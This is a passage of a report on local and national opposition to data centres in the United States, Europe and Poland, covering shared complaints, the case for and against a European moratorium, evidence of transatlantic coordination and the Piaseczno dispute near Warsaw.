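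All three complaints are on the European list. They would probably be there even without any contact between the two movements, because data centres make noise and need electricity and cooling wherever they are built. Both movements also say that data centres create few jobs. The European coalition adds that the AI services run in them destroy jobs elsewhere and reduce the power of the workers who remain.

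Both movements object to secrecy. American companies have asked officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, and some states have begun to restrict these agreements. In Zeewolde, officials negotiated with Meta for two years while keeping its name out of the public record. SOMO cites an investigation that found Microsoft had successfully lobbied the EU to treat important information about data centres as confidential. People who learn about a project late tend to distrust everything else about it, so companies that hide their names may be creating some of the opposition they hope to avoid.

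Both movements also attack the power of large technology companies. Food & Water Action writes that these companies want people to think the build-out is inevitable. The European coalition accuses them of distorting democracy through lobbying and extreme wealth.

The American message is politically broader. In the first Data Center Watch report, 55% of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts were Republicans. They tended to complain about tax breaks and strain on the grid, while Democrats talked more about the environment. Falling property values are a standard American complaint but don't appear on the European list. A conservative could easily support the coalition's objections to public subsidies and discounted electricity, but the coalition puts them beside climate change, surveillance and "private greed". The list reads like one written by and for the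 left, which may limit the coalition's appeal in farming towns like Zeewolde, where farmers were among the opponents.

Three themes are stronger in Europe:

- **Housing.** The complaint about lost grid connections is particularly strong in Dutch cities and west London, where both grid capacity and homes are in short supply.
- **War.** The coalition objects to data centres that support armies and surveillance, as did some of the protesters in Amsterdam.
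- **Dependence on American companies.** Organisers such as Michelle Thorne often raise this. It can't have come from the American campaign, since residents of Ohio have no reason to worry about American control of their data.

The coalition's list has no separate heading for dependence and mentions "foreign tech companies" only under militarisation. That may be deliberate, because a supporter of European-owned data centres could agree with the complaint about dependence and still want to build hundreds of them.

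The list also links AI chatbots to a mental health crisis among young people and blames the supply chain for destructive mining and electronic waste, though both reasons seem far from a planning dispute. A long list helps a coalition of more than 100 groups because each can find its own cause on it, but it may do less to persuade outsiders. Social Change Lab, where Cathy Rogers works, tested 11 arguments against AI in a randomised trial with 3,467 participants. Environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, job losses were a much weaker one and the risk of human extinction was the weakest. People who say they are willing to act may not do so, but the result supports using the reasons that Americans and Europeans already share.

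Neither movement seems to have borrowed the other's slogans. "Stop Dirty Data Centres" came from Britain, and placards in Amsterdam carried phrases such as "Right to Know!" and "Don't feed AI!", Turki reports. American groups often name the place they are defending, as in Don't Dump Data in Peculiar, from Peculiar, Missouri. The only term both movements use constantly is "moratorium". Food & Water Watch's *NY Gov. Hochul Must Sign One-Year AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), for example, calls for a halt to new hyperscale data centres in terms close to the European coalition's, except that the American halt ends after a year.

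### The argument over a European moratorium

Supporters of data centres say they bring growth, jobs and tax revenue, as a Rockefeller Institute (2026) policy brief on New York notes. President Trump has made the argument much more crudely, saying that communities which refuse data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor". TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) quotes him saying that the buildings throw off "tremendous amounts of money".

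This argument has some merit in the United States, where local governments depend heavily on property taxes and a data centre can pay for a lot of schools. In Europe, its merit depends on each country's tax system. Data centres do create construction jobs, but these are temporary, and few people work in the finished building. A moratorium leaves existing data centres running, so its economic cost is what a country loses by building new ones later or not at all.

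Another objection is that a broad moratorium overrides towns that want a data centre. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, had argued for letting local governments make deals with technology companies. Mills had a similar reason for her veto in Maine. A European moratorium would raise this problem on a much larger scale, since a region of northern Sweden with cheap hydropower has little in common with Dublin. Campaigners who complain that Brussels ignores local opinion would need to explain why a moratorium should override mayors who want a data centre.

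The most important argument against a pause is that Europe needs its own computing capacity, because a government that relies on computers in another country has to trust that country to keep them switched on. Even if the EU tripled its capacity, it would still have less than the United States has today.

Max Schulze of Leitmotiv replies that customers use only about a third of the data centre capacity that Germany and the Netherlands already have. The claim is based on Dutch research in which, according to SOMO, Leitmotiv found that data centres use around a third of the power they have reserved on the grid. Operators reserve more than they need on an average day, to cover peaks and future customers, so the figure does not mean that two thirds of the buildings are empty.

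Occupancy figures look quite different from figures for power use. SOMO reports that Digital Realty's European data centres are 69% occupied on average, although some are as low as 6.1%. The two kinds of figure can both be right, because customers may not draw all the power they have booked. If they rent 69% of the space and draw half their booked power, a data centre uses about 35% of its power capacity.

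Empty rooms in an old data centre might also be useless for training AI models without an expensive refit. A rack of ordinary servers uses 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a rack of AI chips uses 50 to 100 and usually needs liquid cooling, according to the European Best Friends network.

Schulze's figures are better evidence for changing how grid connections are allocated than for a moratorium. If data centres are holding power they don't use while schools and homes wait for a connection, regulators could take some of it back. Several countries are moving away from first come, first served and giving priority to projects that are ready to build. Such changes would help housing sooner than a moratorium, which stops new reservations but leaves the old ones in place.

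Campaigners have a stronger reply on independence. A data centre in Europe doesn't have to serve Europeans, and SOMO cites a McKinsey projection that the big technology companies will account for 65% of European demand by 2028. When Dutch local authorities asked Equinix and other operators to set aside part of their space for Dutch and European customers, Equinix refused, and its Dutch director said the company would not change its business model. Tripling capacity on these terms could leave Europe just as dependent on the big technology companies.

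SOMO therefore proposes a narrower moratorium, covering only data centres that big technology companies own, commission or mainly use. This fits the complaint better than a ban by size, since a European university could still build one. A general pause could even help the American companies, because they already own or rent much of the existing capacity and would face less new competition. The narrower moratorium would be difficult to enforce, however. Ownership is public, but colocation companies rarely disclose their customers, and a tenant can change after the building opens.

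Nikolas Becker of the German Society for Computer Science takes a position between the two. He favours building, but only after deciding what the AI is for. He told Turki that Germany and Europe had done well to avoid following every trend and spending money on early mistakes. The coalition asks nearly the same question about need. The disagreement is over whether Europe can stop building without harming itself while people look for the answer.

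Singapore's experience suggests that a pause on new data centres works best when a government has a clear problem to solve and an end in sight. Its land and power were scarce, and the pause lasted three years. But developers spent much of that time building in Johor, across the strait in Malaysia. A moratorium in Ireland or the Netherlands, where the grid is under severe strain, would have a similar justification, but it would probably also lead developers to build in nearby countries. The case for an EU-wide moratorium is weaker, since countries with spare power would have to stop too, and some of the computing would move outside Europe.

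## Do American and European organisers work together?

American and European campaigners seem to run separate campaigns. Some belong to the same international federations, and some Europeans follow the American movement in the news, but there is little published evidence that the two groups plan protests together. Protest can still spread, because people who read about a campaign abroad can try something similar at home.

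### How to tell borrowing from coincidence

Sociologists use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a protest tactic, slogan or demand from one movement to another. *The Cross-National Diffusion of Movement Ideas* (McAdam and Rucht, 1993), the classic account, describes two stages. First, direct ties lead activists in one country to identify with activists in another. Most of the information then travels without personal contact, through channels such as newspapers and television.

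They apply this to the American and German New Left, which had direct ties from early on. For example, Michael Vester of the West German student organisation SDS took part in the 1962 conference at Port Huron, Michigan, where an American organisation with the same initials adopted its manifesto.

If this model is right, similar placards are not enough to show that European organisers borrowed from American ones. The American version should have come first, and the two should share a detail too specific for both groups to have thought of independently. The Europeans should also have known people in the American movement or followed news of it. Anyone in Europe with a phone can now follow an American election, so access to the news is weaker evidence of borrowing than it was in the 1960s, and the shared detail matters more.

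Shared tactics are poor evidence that American and European organisers work together, because tactics soon spread widely. The support demonstration in Amsterdam included a teach-in, a tactic American lecturers invented in 1965, but Europeans have held teach-ins for decades, so this one does not suggest contact with Americans.

Similar movements can also arise without borrowing from each other. Giugni's *The Other Side of the Coin* describes two ways this can happen. People in several countries may react to the same international opportunities, or their national political systems may give protesters similar openings. Each explanation fits part of this case, since the same few companies are building on both continents and residents in most places can object before officials approve a large building. Neither explanation rules out some borrowing.

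The European coalition clearly borrowed from the British campaign Stop Dirty Data Centres, and the two share a name, a format and a coordinator. Nothing nearly as clear connects the coalition to the United States.

### What European organisers say about America

Caro Weber, who hoped the Berlin rally would start a movement like the American one, comes closest to the identification that McAdam and Rucht describe. She didn't mention to Turki any American she had worked with or any method she had copied, so she seems to have watched the Americans from a distance and probably took from them mainly the confidence that such a campaign can grow.

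Organisers can easily gain confidence from news of protests abroad, but they usually need direct contact to learn practical skills. In 2011, Spain's *indignados* drew encouragement from the Arab uprisings largely through the media, but Occupy Wall Street learned how to run open assemblies partly from people who knew the Spanish protests. Similarly, a European council that wanted to copy Seattle's moratorium would need a lawyer's help more than news coverage.

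Claire Godfrey of the Balanced Economy Project also followed the American movement through the news. In her newsletter essay on Stop Dirty Data Centres, she wrote that data centres had "ignited and united" American voters despite their political divisions. Her source on the election is *Blood in the Machine*, a newsletter by the American journalist Brian Merchant, but she credits her essay's recurring question, "what exactly is the rush?", to Bert Hubert, a Dutch software developer.

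When Jahangir compared Europe with the United States, Aurora Gómez and Rosi Leonard talked about their own countries in reply. Gómez likened organising to farming, where you sow seeds and wait for the right moment. These answers are weak evidence against American influence, because an organiser asked about her own campaign will usually talk about it.

Gómez, Leonard and Owen Espley had direct ties with each other because their groups were partners on a 2025 opinion poll. Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Majority of Europeans polled want rules to limit new data centre impacts* (2025) also names AlgorithmWatch's German and Swiss organisations as partners. Practical cooperation of this sort could grow into a joint campaign, but here it was only between European groups.

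### Influence from other countries

When some of these groups started, the United States was not the obvious place to learn from. Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at King's College London, told Euronews in October 2024 that most activist groups were in Europe or Latin America. Judging by Data Center Watch's first count, he may have underestimated the number of American groups, but most of those it found were small and local, and a campaigner in Madrid would have had little reason to hear about them.

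Latin America is a more likely source for the Spanish campaign. Rogers and colleagues write that activists in Uruguay went to court in 2022 to find out what Google was planning, and learned that its cooling system would use about 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. Google later agreed to build a smaller data centre that did not use water for cooling. The Uruguayan slogan, "It's not drought, it's pillage", is close in spirit to the name of Gómez's collective, Your Cloud Dries My River. The two campaigns share a language and a main complaint, and date from about the same time, but this doesn't prove contact, because people in any dry country are likely to ask where the water will come from.

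Some Americans have been looking abroad for ideas. On 25 October, nine days before the midterms, a business news site in Montana shared a WIRED article by Molly Taft under the headline *What the US Movement Against Data Centers Can Learn From Everywhere Else* (2026). The article says that the US has a lot to learn from places as far apart as Ireland and New Zealand, and introduces Paris Marx, author of *Hyperscale*, who has followed data centres around the world for years. In July, Rogers and colleagues had held up the Dutch town of Zeewolde as an example. Any influence between the two movements probably runs in both directions.

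News of the American vote may matter more for later European protests than for the days of action, which were over by the time El Salto's *Rebelión ciudadana en varios países de Europa* (2026) appeared on 9 November. The Spanish article introduces the European protests alongside the Democrats' victories, and says that these and local opposition are slowing technology investors' plans. A Spanish reader could easily take encouragement from that.

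### Organisations on both sides of the Atlantic

The two coalitions have different leaders. The American coalition's coordinating committee has eight state and national organisations, including Third Act, Our Revolution and environmental justice groups, according to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026). The work it describes is domestic. In Indiana, for example, Citizens Action Coalition organised 27 groups to call for a statewide moratorium, and in North Carolina campaigners helped to pass at least 17 local moratoriums.

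The first 20 names on the alphabetical list of Stop Dirty Data Centres' supporters don't include an American organisation. They include a Danish youth climate movement, citizens from the Austrian town of Kronstorf, a residents' group in Devon and Aigua és Vida. Most are the kind of local or national group one would expect in a European campaign, though American names could appear further down the list.

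The clearest overlap is in the international federations. More than 520 organisations signed a letter to Congress in June calling for a national moratorium, and Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) lists Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth among them. Groups with the same names are also involved on the European side.

| Organisation | In the United States | In Europe |
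|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth | Signed the June letter to Congress | Supports the coalition; the Irish group helped to organise the Dublin march |
| Greenpeace | Signed the June letter to Congress | Supports the coalition |
| 350.org | Its co-founder Phil Aroneanu campaigns with the Irreplaceable Action Fund | No documented part in the coalition |
| Pause AI | Has an American sister organisation | Helped to organise a march in London on 28 February |

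National Friends of the Earth groups belong to the same federation but largely choose their own campaigns and raise their own money, so the American and Irish groups could both support a moratorium without discussing it. Contacts between groups within Europe are easier to see. AlgorithmWatch places the Irish group in a European network active in 33 countries, and El Salto's photograph of the Vienna protest comes from Global 2000, the network's Austrian member.

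The same group can also appear on the coalition's list more than once. For example, BOLD Climate Action has a separate entry, although Friends of the Earth Ireland presents it as part of its movement. The more than 100 supporters therefore include some groups with close ties to each other, and those ties probably helped the coalition grow quickly.

Greenpeace is a more likely link between the continents because it has an international office that runs its own campaigns. Greenpeace International's *Break Free from Big Tech* is a petition for a freeze on new "mega" data centres. Rebbani's article on the organisation's website, *Draining water and straining grids*, presents resistance in India, Australia, Chile, Europe and the United States as parts of one story. Greenpeace in Australia also wants a moratorium, according to Rogers and colleagues. The different offices have very likely discussed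 such similar demands, but none of this shows that American staff helped to plan the November protests.

There is less evidence on 350.org. It is probably not on the European coalition's alphabetical list, which starts with the letter A, because a name starting with a number would normally come first. The American campaign is linked to 350.org through Aroneanu and through Third Act, whose founder, Bill McKibben, co-founded 350.org. But these links come from people's histories in the American climate movement and don't connect the campaign to anyone in Dublin or Amsterdam.

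Both movements drew on people who were already campaigning on other issues. Lehuedé described activists from climate justice or digital rights backgrounds. *Climate Activists Take on a New Foe*, an article from the American magazine Grist republished by TRANSCEND Media Service, describes climate groups such as the Sunrise Movement turning to data centres. Some Americans and Europeans may therefore know each other from older climate campaigns, even if they have never worked together against data centres.

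### Shared calls, slogans and guides

There is no known joint call by the two coalitions, which would be the simplest proof of cooperation. The American letter addresses Congress, and Food & Water Watch's announcement of it doesn't mention Europe. The European call addresses elected leaders in Europe and doesn't mention the American movement.

Irish and Spanish campaigners wanted moratoria on data centres by October 2024, according to Euronews. American groups asked Congress for one in Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), a letter dated 8 December. Thorne and colleagues made the case for a European moratorium seven months after that letter, so they could have borrowed the idea from the American groups or from the earlier European campaigns.

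Nothing in the wording of the European call suggests that it was based on the American text. American groups reused their own material in the June letter, which repeats a passage from the December letter almost word for word, including the claim that AI and cryptocurrency are driving the boom. The European call has none of those sentences and doesn't mention cryptocurrency.

One phrase that does match is "stop-dirty-data-centers", which appears in the web address of a campaign page run by the NAACP, the oldest large civil rights organisation in the United States. This is the best candidate for a borrowed slogan, and the dates when each group first used it would help show who could have copied whom. However, environmentalists have applied the word "dirty" to coal, oil and energy for decades, so two groups could easily have come up with the slogan separately. The NAACP's priorities also include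 stricter permits and better health assessments, which are different from a general halt.

The published guides show contact within each continent more clearly than between them. AlgorithmWatch advises European communities to make links "across borders" and says that communities across Europe are already sharing strategies and legal remedies. Its examples of successful resistance and the seven organisations it recommends are all European. Rogers and colleagues point their readers to a guide from the Commons Social Change Library, an Australian collection of campaign materials. Both sets of advice start with finding planning documents and using freedom of information laws, but this is weak evidence of contact because any experienced planning campaigner would suggest the same.

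American and European organisers each coordinate within their own continent, but there is little sign yet of coordination between them. An older AlgorithmWatch article, *With Google as My Neighbor, Will There Still Be Water?*, describes the grassroots groups as active locally and "not part of a broader movement", but in 2026 campaigners on both continents formed large coalitions. Scholars of protest call this a "scale shift", in which separate groups start to coordinate at a higher level. *The Dimensions of Diffusion* distinguishes it from the spread of protest from one site to another.

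### The people and money that could connect them

The July essay by Rogers and colleagues is a small transatlantic project. Cathy Rogers works for Social Change Lab, a British research group, and her two co-authors work in the American movement. One of them, Saul Levin, hosts *The Hum*, a podcast about resistance to data centres, and runs a group chat with about 350 members in 40 states, according to the Grist article. He is well placed to pass practical advice from one continent to the other, but the essay is the only documented product of this cooperation.

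The paper says that campaigners in the United States, and increasingly elsewhere, often lack trainers, legal support and the "connective tissue" that would let communities learn from each other. Its third author, Philip Eubanks, has a reason to stress this, because he runs the Climate Emergency Fund and the passage is an appeal to other funders. But activists who wanted to impress funders could just as easily have boasted about their international network. The complaint that they lack one is some evidence against close cooperation in July.

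The American fund could also be a direct financial link between the two movements. It has paid for disruptive climate protest in Europe before, including by Britain's Just Stop Oil. Eubanks and his co-authors report requests for money from four continents, but they don't name a European data centre group that received any. Even a grant to such a group would not show that the fund chose its tactics or dates. The fund's grant records would show whether the two movements share this funder.

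Journalists have worked together across the Atlantic more visibly than organisers have. Tech Policy Press, the American outlet that published Jahangir's interview, also worked with Mei-Ling McNamara of Investigate Europe to report on labour abuses at data centre construction sites. Such reporting gives campaigners on both continents the same facts, even if they don't speak to each other.

American organisers also have a reason to keep quiet about any foreign contacts. Food & Water Watch says recent reports blamed "foreign adversaries" and the Chinese Communist Party for opposition to data centres, and calls the claims laughable. A group facing such accusations would gain little by publicising calls with activists in Amsterdam. There may therefore be more contact than the published record shows, and interviews with people like Levin and Espley would be more likely to reveal it than another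 search of campaign websites.

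## How did people in Poland read the American example?

Polish journalists and AI companies treated the American protests mostly as a warning of what could happen in Poland. The organisers of the Warsaw protest were more concerned with a building site in Piaseczno, a town just south of the capital, and had been campaigning against it for weeks before the American vote.

### The dispute in Piaseczno

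The residents' group Stop Serwerowni Piaseczno ("Stop the Piaseczno Server Farm") organised the protest outside the Sejm. It opposes a three-storey data centre on Energetyczna Street, on the site of the old Polkolor television-tube factory. The developer is Sien Real, part of the construction group Budimex, according to Michał Duszczyk's article *Opór wobec centrów danych. Coraz więcej Polaków mówi „nie”* (Rzeczpospolita, 21 September 2026).

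Rzeczpospolita has published these figures for the project:

- The nearest house is 35 metres away.
- The data centre would draw more than 70 megawatts of electricity.
- It would have 49 backup generators and about 1.3 million litres of diesel.
- Up to 112 fan-driven coolers would run day and night.

This is very large for Poland. Warsaw's 28 existing data centres have a combined capacity of 159 megawatts, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Data center projects near Warsaw raise concerns among residents* (2026), so a single building would add more than 40% to that total. The diesel would run the generators at that load for about three days.

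Residents fear both noise and heavy water use, and noise looks like the stronger complaint. The project would use dry coolers, which blow air over pipes, like a car radiator, instead of evaporating water. *Hiperskalowe centra danych* (2025), published by the Polish Information Processing Society (PTI), reports that the great majority of European data centres use dry cooling. But the fans are loud. Residents told Duszczyk that each cooler could have a sound power of up to 92 or 93 decibels, and 112 of them together would be about 20 decibels louder than one. The noise level at the nearest house would depend on distance, screens and fan speed, so these numbers don't show whether the project would break the legal limit.

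People are angriest about how late they found out. In *Napięcie w Piasecznie. Dlaczego centra danych powstają właśnie tu?*, an article for the weekly Polityka, Sawka (2026) describes workers felling large trees and then putting up a fence. Grzegorz Rudowski, one of the protest organisers, assumed the trees had been cleared for a water intake and stopped worrying. Neighbours went from door to door asking what was going on, until someone found the documents on the municipality's website, where officials had described the project as a centre for "e-commerce services and data processing services". The deputy mayor replied that everything had been in the public information bulletin, and Rudowski asked who reads that in their free time.

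Polish building law helps explain how this could happen. Only the developer and the owners of property inside a project's official area of impact take part in the permit proceedings, so a household just outside that area may get no notice. Tomasz Ciechomski of the Association of Active Neighbours, which joined the Warsaw protest, also blames zoning. He told Rzeczpospolita (*Centra danych rosną w Polsce. Inwestycje budzą protesty i pytania o przepisy*, 2026) that developers can put data centres on land meant for services, as if they were offices, warehouses or telecommunications infrastructure.

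The dispute grew quickly. Residents demonstrated in Piaseczno on 16 September with placards such as "AI won't pay your bills". They raised money for legal help, started a petition to remove the deputy mayor and asked Prime Minister Donald Tusk to intervene. At a meeting about the project they called on the local authorities to resign, according to Super Express' *„Do dymisji!” Gorąco na spotkaniu w sprawie data center pod Piasecznem*. But some residents defended the investment, according to Kasprzak's (2026) article for the left-wing site Krytyka Polityczna, *Centrum danych w Piasecznie. Mieszkańcy protestują*.

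Interia Biznes' *W Polsce są plany na budowę kolejnych centrów danych* reports that residents of Piaseczno and neighbouring Józefosław have protested against a data centre called LF1 as well as the Sien project. Super Express' *Kolejne data center pod Warszawą. Mieszkańcy nic nie wiedzieli* describes plans for another data centre in the municipality that residents had not known about, with a road that would have crossed their land.

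### Disputes elsewhere in Poland

Residents of Reguły, a village in the municipality of Michałowice, west of Warsaw, have been trying to stop a data centre campus since about 2022, well before the American movement could have inspired them. They have had some success, since the developer has provisionally agreed to move the buildings further from homes.

That is a modest result compared with the American projects that developers abandoned, but many planning disputes end that way. One Piaseczno resident told WP Finanse, in *Protest przeciwko centrom danych. Polakom się "ulało". Wielki roast AI* (2026), that people there were not interested in a smaller data centre and wanted to stop construction for good.

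In the summer of 2026, residents also protested in Bielsko-Biała, a city in the south, and in Domiechowice, near Bełchatów in central Poland. Bełchatów has Europe's largest coal-fired power station, and its strong grid connections may help attract data centre developers. Duszczyk lists further protests in Nowa Wieś and Kajetany, both near Warsaw.

The best example of official secrecy comes from Mory, a village on the western edge of Warsaw. Rzeczpospolita found a sign there announcing a transformer station "with accompanying infrastructure". Behind the fence was a tall building with several halls and plenty of room for other equipment.

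Adam Luboński, an MP from the centrist party Polska 2050, asked the governor of the region whether the developer had completed a full environmental assessment and whether the neighbours had been able to take part in the permit proceedings. The developer's law firm replied instead, assuring him that the cooling system would not use drinking water, that the generators would run only during power cuts and that the regional environmental authority had approved the project. In April Luboński asked the governor why he hadn't replied himself and whether he had checked the lawyers' statements. By 20 November he had received no answer.

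A regional governor who lets a developer's lawyers answer an MP's questions makes it much harder for residents to trust the answers, even though the firm's assurances may all be true.

### The protest outside the Sejm

The Warsaw protest began at 4 p.m. on 6 November. WP Finanse counted several dozen people, fewer than the 100 or so in other reports. The organisers had announced a national demonstration for regulation of the data centre industry, but it soon became a protest against AI itself. The crowd chanted "You use up megawatts, you take away our jobs", which rhymes in Polish. Others shouted for electricity for people, not bots.

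Some of the speakers had no connection with Piaseczno or data centres. A woman who introduced herself as a programmer said that her employer used AI to shift blame onto workers and pressure them, and that the threat of replacement made it impossible to ask for better pay. Emilia Misiewicz, from an artists' collective called Ratujmy Twórczość ("Let's Save Creative Work"), had seen a huge advertisement in central Warsaw with an AI-generated glass bottle, and asked why nobody had simply photographed one.

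Trade unionists and environmentalists also came, according to Super Express' *Protest przed Sejmem. Nie chcą gigantycznych serwerowni obok domów*. The mix of people was quite similar to that in the United States, where objections to a particular building have merged with a wider fear of AI. This probably helped turnout, since a protest about one street in Piaseczno would not have attracted many illustrators. However, it also made the message less clear to the MPs inside, who could do little about glass bottles but could act on planning law.

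Magdalena Potocka, who founded the Piaseczno group, gave domestic reasons for going to parliament. She told WP Finanse that Poland had no national rules for data centres, while a Sejm committee on deregulation was discussing making them even easier to build. She added that the municipality had refused to meet the group, in a reply that arrived two days before the protest. By chance, that was the day after the American election.

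Neither Tusk nor his ministers seem to have replied to the protesters on the day. The nearest thing to an official response came two weeks later, when Rzeczpospolita reported that the development ministry was working on better legislation. According to the report's browser-tab title, Poland wants to speed up investment and put the law in order. New rules might therefore protect neighbours, help developers or try to do both.

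### What the protesters wanted

The Polish groups' demands were not identical to the European coalition's.

| Group | What it wants | Would a pause on new permits be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Dirty Data Centres | An immediate moratorium on large data centres in Europe | Yes, if it lasted until the public had decided what data centres are for |
| Stop Serwerowni Piaseczno | National rules, a state review of existing permits and an end to the Piaseczno project | No, because the project already has its permit |
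| Association of Active Neighbours | Regulation that removes the causes of protest | Only if better rules followed |
| PauseAI in Poland | A public debate on AI and an international agreement on developing it safely | No |

Ciechomski's position is the most conciliatory. He told Rzeczpospolita that his association does not want to hold back Polish technology or weaken the country's digital sovereignty (its control over its own data and computers). He believes the industry needs regulation to grow, and that "the costs of this development cannot be local and the profits global". Potocka also says her group is not against technology.

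The difference between the Polish campaigners and the European coalition is easy to overstate. Ciechomski's association is also behind an online petition to block data centre projects, and Rochowicz and Szymczyk-Przewoźna report that the crowd outside the Sejm demanded a halt to permits for large ones. A campaigner can want both a pause now and good rules later. But someone who talks to a business newspaper about sustainable development is trying to reassure people who might otherwise dismiss the protesters as opponents of progress.

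For Piaseczno, the review of existing permits matters more than a moratorium. A freeze on new permits, like those in Seattle and New York, would not affect the site on Energetyczna Street. The residents need someone to find a legal fault in the permit, or they need the developer to give up. Sawka writes that construction is already settled and should finish in 2029.

### How Polish coverage of America changed

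In July Polish journalists presented the American protests as a curiosity. Writing for the technology site Telepolis, Banasiak reported on New York's moratorium under the headline *Polska cieszy się jak dziecko, a ci blokują na rok* (roughly, "Poland is happy as a child, while they impose a one-year block"). The headline assumes that Poles were pleased to be getting data centres and would find New York's decision odd.

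A few days later the Catholic daily Nasz Dziennik published a report from the Polish Press Agency on the American protests of 18 July. *USA* (2026) said that pictures online suggested most of the protests drew only several dozen people. The Warsaw protest in November was therefore about as big as a typical American one, but Americans had held more than 140 on the same day.

Telepolis' *Masowe protesty wymierzone w centra danych. Jedna rzecz zaskakuje* called it surprising that data centres had "united Americans", since voters on both sides of politics criticised them. This was probably the most useful American lesson for Polish politicians that summer, because it meant no party had yet claimed the issue.

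In his article of 21 September, Duszczyk wrote that resistance in Poland was already causing serious trouble for some investors. Several AI companies refused to comment publicly but told him off the record that local opposition was growing and could slow down investment, as had happened in countries with moratoria. This is the clearest case of Polish businesses taking the foreign example seriously. They had reason to keep quiet, because a company that publicly admits to fearing protests may encourage more of them.

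Duszczyk drew on examples from outside the United States to describe the harm that data centres can do. He wrote about electricity bills in Ireland, a petition over waste heat in the English town of Slough, and wetlands that had almost dried out near Google's data centres in Quilicura, Chile. Polish readers worried about a local project had plenty of examples before the midterms, most of them closer to home than the United States.

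In November Duszczyk used the American election to make a political argument, that politicians could no longer marginalise the movement. The Polish edition of Benton's preview went further than the English one. In the summary of Euronews' *Europejskie organizacje żądają moratorium na energochłonne centra danych* (2026), European activists are bringing a *bunt* (revolt or rebellion) to Europe after the American vote.

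Between July and November, the American story changed from one about voters in both parties disliking data centres to one about the party closest to the industry losing an election. The newer story is more worrying for Poland's government, which promotes data centres enthusiastically, but it rests on weaker evidence.

Interest in the comparison faded quickly once journalists had a Polish protest to write about. WP Finanse and Super Express reported on the Warsaw protest that evening without mentioning America in their headlines or summaries. Warsaw Business Journal on 14 November, Rzeczpospolita on 20 November and Polityka at the end of the month did not mention it there either.

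### The government, the industry and the gigafactory

No Polish minister or industry body seems to have publicly rejected the comparison with America. Ministers and industry bodies have generally talked instead about Poland's need for its own computing power.

Poland's development ministry set out the government's position in a letter of 8 July answering an MP's questions (Ministerstwo Rozwoju i Technologii, 2026). It called data centres strategically important and credited them with 41,000 jobs, 10.6 billion złoty of economic output and 4.3 billion złoty of public revenue in 2025. It also counted about 101 data centres in Poland, which would mean about 400 jobs at each. Like the Irish government's figure, the jobs total must include many people who work outside the data centres, probably including some of the customers' staff.

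The state also subsidises the industry. The ministry writes that eight active support decisions cover data centre projects worth about 3 billion złoty, but elsewhere in the letter it counts only five, one of them for a factory. A draft programme would make data centres eligible for government grants. The ministry welcomes the European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act as a chance for Poland to strengthen its position in the region. The protesters' European partners want to change the proposal.

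Officials expect the electricity demand of Polish data centres to grow rapidly. PTI puts it at 200 to 213 megawatts, about 80% of it around Warsaw, and cites forecasts of 500 to 600 megawatts by 2030. The grid operator plans for 1,200 megawatts by 2034. The ministry says there are plans to raise the available connection capacity to about 5 gigawatts by 2040, around 24 times the present demand. Developers won't use all of that capacity, but using even a fraction of it would bring disputes like the one in Piaseczno to many more towns.

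The ministry lists the Polish Data Center Association as one of three industry associations with which it discusses the sector. Shortly before the Warsaw protest, the association's managing director, Piotr Kowalski, told a parliamentary group that online banking, telemedicine and public services would be impossible without data centres. That is true, but the residents object to the location and size of one data centre, in Piaseczno, and most of Poland's online banking already runs without it.

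Dariusz Standerski, a state secretary at the digital affairs ministry, says that Europe can either build what it needs at home or become completely dependent on others (Link Leaders, *Gateway Poland 2026*, a press release for an industry event). WP Finanse's *"Sprawa się rypła". Nie chcą fabryki XXI w. Awantura pod Warszawą* (2026) reports that supporters of projects like the one in Piaseczno use the same argument.

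The American comparison works badly here, because Americans who oppose a data centre rarely face this charge. People take it seriously in Poland, which borders Ukraine and Russia, and Ciechomski's denial shows that campaigners know this. They could reply that a building in Poland may not be under Polish control. The company behind the Mory project, for example, has a Dutch shareholder.

The argument matters most for the Polish government's bid to host an AI gigafactory, one of a few very large sites for training AI models that the European Union wants to help finance. Each would have about 100,000 advanced chips. Paweł Rożyński, a columnist for Rzeczpospolita, sees the project as a chance for Poland to stop being a technological subcontractor. Duszczyk thinks there is an enormous risk that it will meet the same resistance as other Polish data centres.

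He cites an estimate by CAISA, a Danish research centre on AI in society, that one gigafactory could raise Denmark's electricity consumption by about 1.5%. Denmark uses roughly 37 terawatt-hours a year, so the increase would average about 63 megawatts, slightly less than the Piaseczno project. The estimate looks low, because 100,000 of today's chips would need at least 100 megawatts. Either way, a gigafactory would cause arguments similar to those in Piaseczno if the government put it near people's homes.

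A gigafactory would also attract opposition from people who would object wherever it was built. Maya Ozbayoglu, an activist from Toruń with PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, has called on the digital affairs ministry to hold a public debate on how to develop AI safely. A developer can satisfy some neighbours by moving a building, as in Reguły, but that would not address her concerns.

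### Could Polish campaigners do what the Americans did?

The American campaign succeeded mainly because local councils could reject data centres. Polish councils have less power to do so. The head of the county usually issues building permits, and must grant one if the application complies with the law and the local zoning plan. A municipal council's main power is over the plan, so it has to act before a developer applies. Where there is no plan, the mayor can suspend an application for some months while the council prepares a plan. These powers do not allow a council to declare a moratorium as Seattle did, and rewriting the plan now would not cancel the Piaseczno permit.

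Poles have more direct votes than many other Europeans. A municipality must hold a referendum if 10% of its voters sign a petition, and the result is binding if turnout reaches 30%. In 2009 six municipalities around the town of Lubin voted overwhelmingly against an open-cast coal mine, which nobody has built. But a local referendum can only cover matters within the municipality's powers. Voters in Piaseczno could probably tell their council to stop zoning land for data centres, but they could not revoke a permit or ban data centres outright, as several towns in Ohio did.

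They could also vote to remove the mayor. A recall requires the same share of signatures, and turnout must be at least three fifths of the number who voted in the mayor's election. The deputy mayor is an appointee, so residents have to ask the mayor to dismiss him. A recall would be the closest Polish equivalent to the vote in Cascade Locks, Oregon, where a new port board cancelled the data centre, but in Piaseczno a new mayor would inherit a valid permit.

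The timing of elections doesn't help residents much either. The next local elections are due in 2029, when the data centre should be finished. The next parliamentary election is due by autumn 2027, which leaves time for campaigners to make data centres an issue and for the government to change the law.

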